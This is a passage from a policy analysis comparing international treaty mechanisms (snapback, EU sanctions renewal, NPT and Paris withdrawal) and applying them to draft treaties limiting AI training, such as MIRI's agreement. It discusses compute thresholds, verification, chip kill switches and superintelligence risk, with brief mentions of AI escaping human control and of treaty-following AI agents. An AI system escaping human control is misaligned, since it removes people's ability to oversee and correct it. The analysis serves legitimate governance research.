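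Iran called the result a "conditional indefinite extension". The wording hardly supports this view, because the decision continues the treaty indefinitely and mentions the other promises only in its preamble, which "emphasizes" them. The test ban has never entered into force, talks on weapons material have not begun, and the Middle East has no nuclear-weapon-free zone. American and Russian stockpiles have fallen from about 40,000 warheads, the figure Malaysia gave in 1995, to roughly 11,000, but the end of the Cold War probably explains more of that reduction than the promises do. Governments without nuclear weapons used their leverage in 1995 to obtain these commitments, but they have had no later renewal date at which to enforce them.

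### How snapback reversed the Security Council veto

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments worried that if Iran later broke the deal, Russia or China would veto new UN sanctions. The Security Council dealt with this in Resolution 2231, which the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) reproduces. The procedure, known as snapback, worked as follows:

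1. A state taking part in the deal notified the Council of what it believed was a significant failure to carry out the commitments.
2. The Council had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to.
3. If the resolution failed, six earlier sanctions resolutions applied again after the thirtieth day.
4. The state that complained could stop the process by telling the Council that the problem had been resolved.

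Russia and China could no longer protect Iran with a veto, because the Council was voting on whether to continue the sanctions relief, and the United States, Britain or France could veto its continuation. Russia and China accepted this arrangement for one country and for ten years. If nobody used snapback by 18 October 2025, the power to use it would expire with the rest of the resolution.

The United States made the first attempt to trigger snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Nearly all the other Council members, including Britain and France, replied that it was no longer a participant and so was not entitled to start the process. The UN did not restore the sanctions.

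France, Germany and Britain triggered the procedure on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it would have expired. They offered to support extending the deadline if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. On 19 September only four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, while nine voted against and two abstained (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). The resolution was five votes short of passing, so no one needed to veto it. Nine votes would have been enough to pass new sanctions under the ordinary procedure, but Russia or China could have vetoed them.

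A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the deadline by six months failed by the same margin. Russia's ambassador said "there will be no snapback", and Iran's foreign minister called the attempt "null and void", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). The UN Secretariat has treated the sanctions as back in force since 27 September.

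According to Security Council Report (2025), Russia and China argued that the three European governments had lost the right to use snapback because they had broken their own commitments and reimposed national sanctions. Russia added that they had not followed the deal's dispute procedure. Britain answered that Resolution 2231 required only a notification from a participant. The text favours Britain, since it refers to what the complaining state "believes" and only encourages use of the dispute procedure. But the argument about standing is not frivolous, because states often maintain that a government cannot rely on a bargain it has broken, and the Council's members had refused to accept the American notification in 2020.

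### What snapback did not restore

The sanctions returned automatically, but the means of monitoring them did not. The Council committee that oversees the sanctions works by consensus. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), China and Russia deny that the committee still exists and have blocked its reports, an American update to the sanctions list and the appointment of eight experts to investigate violations. They also blocked the Council's monthly programme of work in March and June 2026 because it included a briefing on the committee. The Council held both briefings anyway, because no permanent member can veto a procedural vote.

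The experts' mandate also had an end date, 26 September 2026. On 17 September the Council voted on whether to extend it for another year. Nichols (2026) reports in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that eleven members were in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the extension. The United States argued that the veto would help those who profit from evading the sanctions. Russia argued that the panel had no legal basis because the sanctions it served no longer existed.

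The sanctions themselves remain in effect, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Russia and China cannot formally lift them without a resolution that the United States, Britain or France could veto. But they can ignore the sanctions, and without experts the Council will have less independent evidence of who does. After Russia ended the UN's monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in 2024, a group of governments including the United States, Britain, France and Germany set up their own team. These governments may do the same for Iran.

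Snapback also did not restore the restraints on Iran. The resolution recorded Iran's warning that it would treat renewed sanctions as a reason to stop carrying out the deal. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, before the Europeans triggered snapback, and UN inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's stock of enriched uranium since then. The effect of the sanctions is therefore hard to separate from that of the war.

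An AI treaty could use a similar procedure for rewards. If members sold advanced chips to a country that had accepted inspections, the sales could stop thirty days after a complaint unless the parties voted to continue them. This could be effective against a country that depended on the chips. Between the United States and China, it would let either government end the bargain by filing a complaint, much like a right to leave.

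### From six-monthly renewal to an open-ended freeze

The EU changed a default while its sanctions on Russia were already in force. It had frozen the Russian central bank's assets in 2022. SIEPS (2025), a Swedish institute that studies European policy, explains that all 27 governments then had to renew the freeze and the EU's other sanctions every six months.

EU governments had renewed their earlier economic sanctions on Russia about twenty times since 2015 without a lapse, even though each renewal required unanimity. But Hungary repeatedly held up renewals, and in March 2025 the other governments removed several people from the sanctions list to get its consent. Renewal became riskier when the EU began planning to use frozen Russian assets to support a loan to Ukraine, because one government could release the assets within six months by blocking a renewal.

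On 12 December 2025 the EU adopted a separate ban on transferring the assets back to Russia. It used Article 122 of an EU treaty, which covers economic emergencies and requires only a qualified majority. Euronews (2025) puts the assets at €210 billion and reports another motive, fear that the United States might seek control of the money for a settlement with Moscow. Hungary and Slovakia voted against the ban but could not block it.

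The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) describes the ban as temporary and requires an annual review, but gives no end date. The ban should end when Russia has stopped the war, paid Ukraine enough for reconstruction and ceased to pose a serious risk to Europe's economy. Even then, the European Commission must propose a change and a qualified majority (15 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the EU's population) must approve it. Thirteen governments, or a smaller group with more than 35% of the population, could therefore keep the ban in place.

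The legal basis is open to challenge. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze is mainly foreign policy, for which EU law normally requires unanimity, and that the EU exceeded its powers. The Council answers that money returned to Russia could prolong the war and pay for sabotage in Europe, which would damage the economy. That is plausible, but almost any serious foreign threat has economic effects, so the same reasoning could remove many other vetoes.

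SIEPS warns that outvoted governments may retaliate by blocking later decisions that still require unanimity. They would soon have the chance, because the rest of the sanctions, including most trade restrictions, still need unanimous renewal. SIEPS also criticises the lack of democratic control under Article 122, which bypasses the European Parliament.

### A default cannot hold a state that leaves

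A treaty that renews by default can still lose members, and its exit clause may let one member end it for all. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships of five powers, would have continued after 1936 if none of them had given notice to terminate it, but notice from any one of them would end it for all five. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits ended two years later.

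Most modern treaties stay in force among the remaining parties when one leaves. A notice period is the usual protection against a sudden exit. Koremenos and Nau compared withdrawal terms in *Exit, No Exit* (2010), and Finke uses their data to judge how much notice a limit on AI should require. Four months would be at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements they analysed, so most require longer. Security treaties can be quicker to leave. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both require three months' notice, while the Paris Agreement requires a year.

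Longer withdrawal terms can delay a state's exit. The Paris Agreement barred any party from giving notice of withdrawal during its first three years. President Trump announced the first American withdrawal in June 2017, but it could not take effect until November 2020, and the United States rejoined under President Biden about three months later. The delay kept the country formally in the agreement for most of Trump's first term, but it did not make his administration pursue the American climate target.

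The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a state to leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The state must give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council and explain those events. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 but suspended it one day before the three months ran out. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. It blamed hostile American policy and a resolution by the UN's nuclear inspectors. Many parties never accepted the withdrawal, but North Korea went on to test a nuclear weapon in 2006. The United States still considers it in violation of the treaty.

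Such exits are uncommon. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), Helfer counted about 1,500 withdrawals from roughly 5,400 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, a small number given that these treaties often have dozens of members. In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found about 200 withdrawals from 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945. They linked these withdrawals more to diverging foreign-policy preferences and other members' departures than to nationalism. No state has left the Biological Weapons Convention, and only North Korea has tried to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

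These averages are less reassuring for an AI agreement, which would depend heavily on two countries. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice and several arms treaties, and in January 2026 it announced its withdrawal from 66 international organisations in a single order. Exit statistics also exclude states that stay in a treaty while ignoring it. The Soviet Union never left the Biological Weapons Convention, because it could run its weapons programme in secret.

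### Do permanent defaults lock in bad rules?

The main objection to permanent defaults is that they preserve mistakes and make cautious governments unwilling to join. Suppose the forty-state treaty on AI training continued unless every party agreed to end it. If each party had an independent 90% chance of wanting it to end, the treaty would still survive about 98.5% of the time. Letting two-thirds of the parties end it would prevent that result, although the United States or China could still leave a treaty that most parties wanted to keep.

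WTO disputes are evidence for the objection. Rulings take effect almost automatically, but members have adopted no authoritative interpretations of the rules in thirty years, according to *Arrested Norm Development*.

The evidence that permanence deters states from joining is weaker. West Germany and Italy resisted a permanent Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, and Russia and China accepted snapback only for a limited time. But the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement have no end date, and nearly every state has joined them. Both allow withdrawal, so governments may worry less about a treaty being permanent if they can leave it.

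Supporters of permanent agreements often reply that scheduled reviews can keep the rules current without the danger of expiry. Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have tried this since 1995. Kimball and Rydell note that the parties agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament in 2000 and 22 actions in 2010. The treaty also survived the reviews that ended without agreement, but the nuclear powers could disregard many of the steps they had accepted without putting the treaty at risk.

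Nigeria had warned in 1995 that extending the treaty indefinitely would remove the pressure to negotiate disarmament. The 25-year periods it preferred would have required another decision around 2020. A majority would probably have renewed the treaty then, but governments without nuclear weapons could have asked for something in return. Indefinite extension with reviews removed both the risk of expiry and that leverage.

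Reviews worked better under the Montreal Protocol because the parties could respond to them with binding adjustments. The protocol requires a scientific and technical assessment at least every four years. A review that found an AI treaty's compute threshold too high would do much less if one party could block lowering it.

Drafters could instead have the cap change by default. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, a cap meant to hold capability steady would have to fall by about 65% a year. The treaty could set that schedule in advance and let a two-thirds majority alter it. The parties would not have to agree on every reduction, but a schedule based on a poor estimate would stay in force until two-thirds of them agreed to correct it. If progress in algorithms slowed, the cap would begin to prohibit systems that the parties had meant to allow, and the countries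 with the largest AI industries would have the most reason to leave.

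## How do draft AI safety treaties handle vetoes, updates and exit?

Researchers outside government have proposed several treaties to limit AI training. The most complete is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published in November 2025. MIRI thinks artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would probably cause a catastrophe if developers built it with current methods.

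*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* shares most of the MIRI draft's articles but gives more states a say. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that makes the same argument as the MIRI draft. Finke's recommendations, from July 2026, focus on how a limit should end. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and outlines a new treaty.

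### Who would hold a veto

Any country could join the MIRI agreement, but an Executive Council would run it. The Council's only initial members would be the United States and China, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says they may "perhaps ultimately" remain the only ones. The Council would decide by consensus, so either country could veto any decision. The drafters argue that a small council can act faster and that no agreement could work without these two countries.

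This resembles an arrangement that Maggi and Morelli thought might suit unequal states, in which only powerful states hold vetoes. If forty states joined, the thirty-eight without vetoes could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years. But they could not block or opt out of an amendment once the Council agreed to it. India or France would therefore give up a protection that the Vienna Convention normally provides.

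The Council also needs consensus to adopt the treaty's budget and to appoint the head of the Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates inspections and proposes changes to the limits. The United States or China could therefore block the budget or keep the post empty, as the United States did with seats on the WTO's appeals body.

Either could also veto a "challenge inspection", a short-notice visit to a suspected site, even if the site was its own. The drafters modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its default, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

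If Anyone Builds It proposes a fifteen-member council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. No member has a veto. A majority can approve a challenge inspection, and two-thirds can appoint or remove the director.

Scholefield and colleagues would leave the main technical decisions to a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in Britain and several other countries. Their outline has no voting rule, so it is unclear what would happen if the American and Chinese institutes disagreed. China has no single official institute, but researchers have identified five Chinese organisations that together do similar work.

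The MIRI draft has no article on entry into force. Unless negotiators added one, the Vienna Convention's default would require every negotiating state to ratify the treaty before it took effect. That would mean two ratifications if the United States and China negotiated it alone, or forty if forty states did.

### How the limits would change

The MIRI draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already used about three times that much. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, while smaller runs need no permission. The draft caps further training of existing models at 10^23 operations.

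The Technical Body can propose new figures, but either Council member can veto them. In an emergency, the body's director can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both Council members approve it. A member might also be able to veto the change before then, because the draft gives each member a veto over the Technical Body's decisions without clearly excluding emergency ones.

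If Anyone Builds It has the same emergency power but a different way to make the change last. If the fifteen council members cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those voting decides. Only ten members need to be present, so as few as six could lower the limit for every party. The treaty's main text is much harder to change, because any party can block an amendment. Like the Montreal Protocol, the treaty has separate rules for changing figures and text, but it lacks the protocol's double majority, which protects each group of countries.

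Earlier writers also expected frequent changes. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil's 2023 draft would have had the parties review the threshold at least once a year, and Heim and Koessler thought it might need revising every couple of months.

Finke is mainly concerned with when governments should raise the limit. He judges possible conditions for doing so by four criteria, listed here in order of importance:

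- Accuracy: the condition should track whether the risks have really fallen, even if companies try to game it.
- Sovereignty: each state should keep enough freedom to change course if its view of AI changes.
- Verifiability: the parties should be able to tell whether someone has met the condition.
- Precedent: governments are more likely to trust a method that has worked in other treaties.

These criteria often conflict. Everyone can verify that an end date has arrived, but that doesn't show whether AI has become safer. Progress in safety research is a more accurate condition but harder to measure. A period without serious AI accidents is fairly easy to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could deliberately cause one. Finke also considers waiting until governments have created a joint AI project. If the treaty required a particular state to take part, that state could keep the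 limit in force by staying out.

Finke concludes that governments should start with a fixed limit and create an organisation to propose the conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. They would take effect only if the parties accepted them, which would protect governments if the organisation turned out to be too strict or too lax.

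### How long the treaties last and how a state leaves

Finke gives the parties five years to agree on those conditions. If they fail, they can agree to a two-year extension or let the treaty end. One party could therefore end the limit by rejecting the conditions and then refusing the extension. Finke suggests the treaty could instead name a smaller group of states whose agreement is enough. This would remove most potential holdouts, but the group would almost certainly include the United States and China.

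The MIRI draft has no end date. Its drafters want the limits to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They suggest signs that development has become safe, such as a record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) over several years, but the articles do not make these signs binding. Either the United States or China could therefore keep the limits in place indefinitely, and either could also stop the other from tightening them.

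A state may leave if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, but it must give twelve months' notice. During that year it has to hand over or permanently disable its chipmaking equipment and every cluster of AI chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025). The drafters acknowledge that these terms go beyond those they found in earlier treaties. After leaving, the state can still face "protective actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

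Finke's four-month notice period for withdrawal matches the shortest time yet taken to build a frontier data centre. If an outsider with enough chips for a training run at the legal limit began building, members that gave notice at once would be free of the limit by the time the outsider could start training. With a year's notice, members could still be bound while the outsider overtook them. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier.

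| Draft | Who can block adoption | Who can block an update | What happens if nobody agrees | How a party leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | No rule given; in practice, the United States or China | The United States or China | The old limit stays | Twelve months' notice and surrender of large chip clusters |
| If Anyone Builds It | No rule given | No single council member; any party can block an amendment to the main text | A council majority decides on thresholds | Same as the MIRI draft |
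| Finke | No rule given; assumes that NATO members and China sign | Any party, unless the treaty names a smaller group | The treaty ends after five years | Four months' notice, citing extraordinary events |
| Scholefield and colleagues | No rule given; the United States and China must join for it to be effective | Unclear, since the safety institutes have no voting rule | Not specified | Not specified |

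### Why a compute threshold goes out of date

A limit on computing power weakens over time unless states update it, because algorithms keep improving, by about threefold a year according to the MIRI draft. A limit on CFCs does not have this problem, since a tonne of CFCs does about as much damage to the ozone layer today as it did in 1987.

The table shows how this would affect the draft's limits if research continued and nobody changed the limits. It assumes sixteen H100 chips run at their full rated speed. Real training runs are slower, perhaps by half.

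| Years after signing | Operations needed to match a 10^24 run at signing | Time needed on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days |

If a government kept vetoing updates, then after a little more than four years a developer could match a 10^24-operation run with fewer than 10^22 operations, and so would not need an inspector's approval. The developer could also do the work on sixteen chips, a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring. All of this could happen while the treaty was in force and every party was obeying it.

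The drafters' main answer is to restrict research that makes training more efficient. Training runs above 10^22 operations could use only techniques on an approved list. If this worked, the figures in the table would change much more slowly. The drafters think it is feasible partly because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers. But some of this research needs only a few people and ordinary computers, so it would be harder to detect than a large data centre.

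Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A schedule of annual cuts could not account for such a jump in advance, so someone would still need the authority to lower the limit quickly.

### If one party blocks a lower threshold

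Suppose that three years into the treaty, tests show that a run of 10^23 operations could produce a dangerous system. The United States wants to lower the cap to 3 × 10^22, and China refuses.

Under the MIRI draft, the director could impose the lower cap for thirty days, after which China could restore the old one. But every Chinese run above 10^22 operations would still need approval from American inspectors. They could refuse any run above 3 × 10^22, and the draft doesn't limit their reasons. China could do the same to American runs. The dispute might then stop all training above 10^22, a stricter limit than either government wanted.

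The approval rule is therefore more robust than the rule for changing the cap. When the two governments disagree about a cap, the looser cap stays, but when they disagree about a training run, the run cannot start. This protection would disappear once developers could build dangerous systems with fewer than 10^22 operations, because lowering that threshold also needs both governments' consent. Inspectors could also block a harmless medical model to hurt a competitor, and enough such abuse could persuade the other government to leave.

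The larger council in *If Anyone Builds It* could outvote China within about a day. That rule is better if China obeys the decision, but China might leave the treaty instead. The draft is also more permissive towards individual runs. A developer may go ahead with a planned run below the cap if the agency does not respond within thirty days, although the agency can extend the deadline.

Finke's recommendation has no procedure for lowering the cap. If efficiency tripled each year, a run at the cap after five years would match one that needed 243 times as many operations at the start. Finke expects some progress to continue under the cap, but probably few governments that feared a catastrophe would accept that much.

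The institutes proposed by Scholefield and colleagues could require a pause if they judged a model too risky, without first lowering the threshold. This would help with models they already audit, but an outdated threshold would still let other dangerous models escape an audit.

### If a new government wants out

If a new American president decided to leave the treaty, the MIRI draft would give the United States a year to dismantle or hand over much of its AI industry, the world's largest. A government leaving to build more advanced AI would be very unlikely to give up the chips it needed.

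China could respond with sanctions, but an attack on American data centres could start a nuclear war. The surrender clause therefore fails against the United States, and would against China for the same reason. It might work against a smaller country that relied on imported chips. The drafters note that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

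Draft AI safety treaties mention stronger options for handling exit. Two governments could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's large chip clusters, or chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep running. A state that left would then lose its computing power even if it refused to cooperate. But the same chips would serve hospitals, banks and other ordinary users, so a rival could threaten to shut them down during an unrelated crisis. The switches would also be an obvious target for hackers. Few governments would accept these risks unless they feared superintelligence more.

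The notice period is more likely to hold. If the United States gave notice on 1 March, China could give its own the next day and would be free of the limits one day after the United States, so neither would legally get a significant head start. The treaty would still collapse, but a longer notice period would leave more time to negotiate or for the president to reconsider. Finke's four months leaves very little. It may also give the remaining members less warning than it appears to, because a leaving country that already has dozens of data centres doesn't need time to build one.

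However, harsh exit terms could keep governments from joining, or encourage the violations that Finke warns about. A president who faced the surrender clause might prefer to stay in the treaty and cheat secretly rather than leave openly.

### If a country outside the treaty catches up

The MIRI drafters expect that if the United States and China stopped without restraining anyone else, the next country would probably reach the current frontier in a couple of years. Their draft would forbid members to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders, and would allow members to stop outsiders from renting chips in their data centres. These restrictions should work against most countries for some time because few companies make the necessary equipment. They would become less effective each year, since outsiders could continue the research that members had banned and so need fewer chips.

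If the embargo failed, members could take protective actions, with force as a last resort. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but many governments do not accept that this right covers a danger that may be years away. A treaty among members also cannot remove an outsider's protection under the Charter. The United States and China could probably overpower a small country regardless of the law, but a nuclear-armed outsider such as Russia would have much less reason to believe a threat of force from them.

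In this case, Finke's withdrawal clause would let the members stay ahead, as he intended. But they would do so by abandoning the limit, and the race would resume with another competitor. So an outsider that wanted the treaty to fail might only need to start building.

Persuading the outsider to join would be safer. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade restrictions and a share in AI's benefits the most promising incentives, but their outline does not turn these into clauses. The MIRI draft does offer members one practical benefit, the ability to buy AI chips and use them under supervision.

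### Can any clause bind a great power?

Sceptics can fairly object that none of these treaties could force the United States or China to comply. In the MIRI draft, only the Executive Council can formally find a party in violation, so an accused Council member can veto the finding. Finke assumes that the great powers would face only minor material penalties and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He adds that reputation matters most if countries with and without advanced AI continue to trade profitably, which is uncertain.

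One reply is that states would not need much forcing, because no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity, as Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. This would persuade only governments that believe the danger is real. The MIRI drafters acknowledged that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt. They expect views to change as leaders learn more about the risks, but leaders might also learn that advanced AI is less dangerous than MIRI fears.

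*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, explores a more speculative answer, in which governments could make their promises more credible by using AI agents built to follow the text of a treaty. An agent that ran a state's data centres, for example, might refuse to start a forbidden training run. The article acknowledges unsolved technical, legal and political problems. Other governments would also need evidence that the state had not secretly replaced the agent with one more obedient to its government, so this approach would depend on inspections too.

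The objection is right that neither a notice period nor an approval rule would stop a determined great power. But a notice period can delay an exit, and an approval rule can make an unauthorised run an unmistakable violation. The clauses could therefore give that state's officials more opportunity to object and its rival time to respond.

### Does verification matter more than voting rules?

The MIRI drafters treat verification as the key to an agreement between governments that distrust each other. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the proposed treaty, one of them compares closing a data centre with decommissioning nuclear weapons under the START treaties, where each side wanted to check that the other had decommissioned its weapons.

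Suspicion alone can end a treaty that every state is obeying, whatever its voting rule. In the earlier example of a cap on dangerous systems, each capable state gains 5 if all of them observe the cap and loses 2 by observing it. A government that thinks its rival is cheating with probability p therefore expects to get 5(1 − p) − 2, or 3 − 5p, from complying. If it could get 1 by racing instead, it complies only while p is below 0.4. If it could get 2, it complies only while p is below 0.2.

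Large data centres are fairly easy to find. A site with more than 10,000 H100-class chips shows up in satellite images, and one with hundreds of thousands uses as much electricity as a small city. Smaller clusters are harder to locate, and governments would have to trace chips sold before the treaty. Inspectors would initially need continuous access to the sites, because current chips have no secure way to report how they are being used. Inspectors could also slow the connections between chips, which would make large-scale training impractical but still let the chips run existing models.

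Verification has also become harder since the drafters wrote their text. In August 2025 they thought that existing models could do little to help create superintelligence, so inspectors could focus on the training of new ones. Models are now much better at research. A treaty signed today would probably also need inspectors to monitor what existing models are doing, which the drafters expected to be more invasive and possibly less reliable.

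Voting rules determine whether inspectors can do their work, although the sceptics are right that even a perfect rule would be worthless if nobody could detect a violation. In the MIRI draft, a single Council member could block a challenge inspection, a new monitoring method or the inspectors' budget. Russia used such a veto in 2024 to end the UN experts' monitoring of sanctions on North Korea.

The draft treaty does protect some verification from a veto. The United States and China would each run an independent monitoring programme, using satellites and other intelligence, and the Technical Body would have to share everything it learned with both. These programmes would be most useful for finding large sites, while a hidden cluster or a secret research team might be found only through an informer or an inspection. The Council could make inspections much harder to block by copying the Chemical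 Weapons Convention's default, so that a challenge inspection went ahead unless both members objected. Neither country could then block an inspection of its own data centres by itself.
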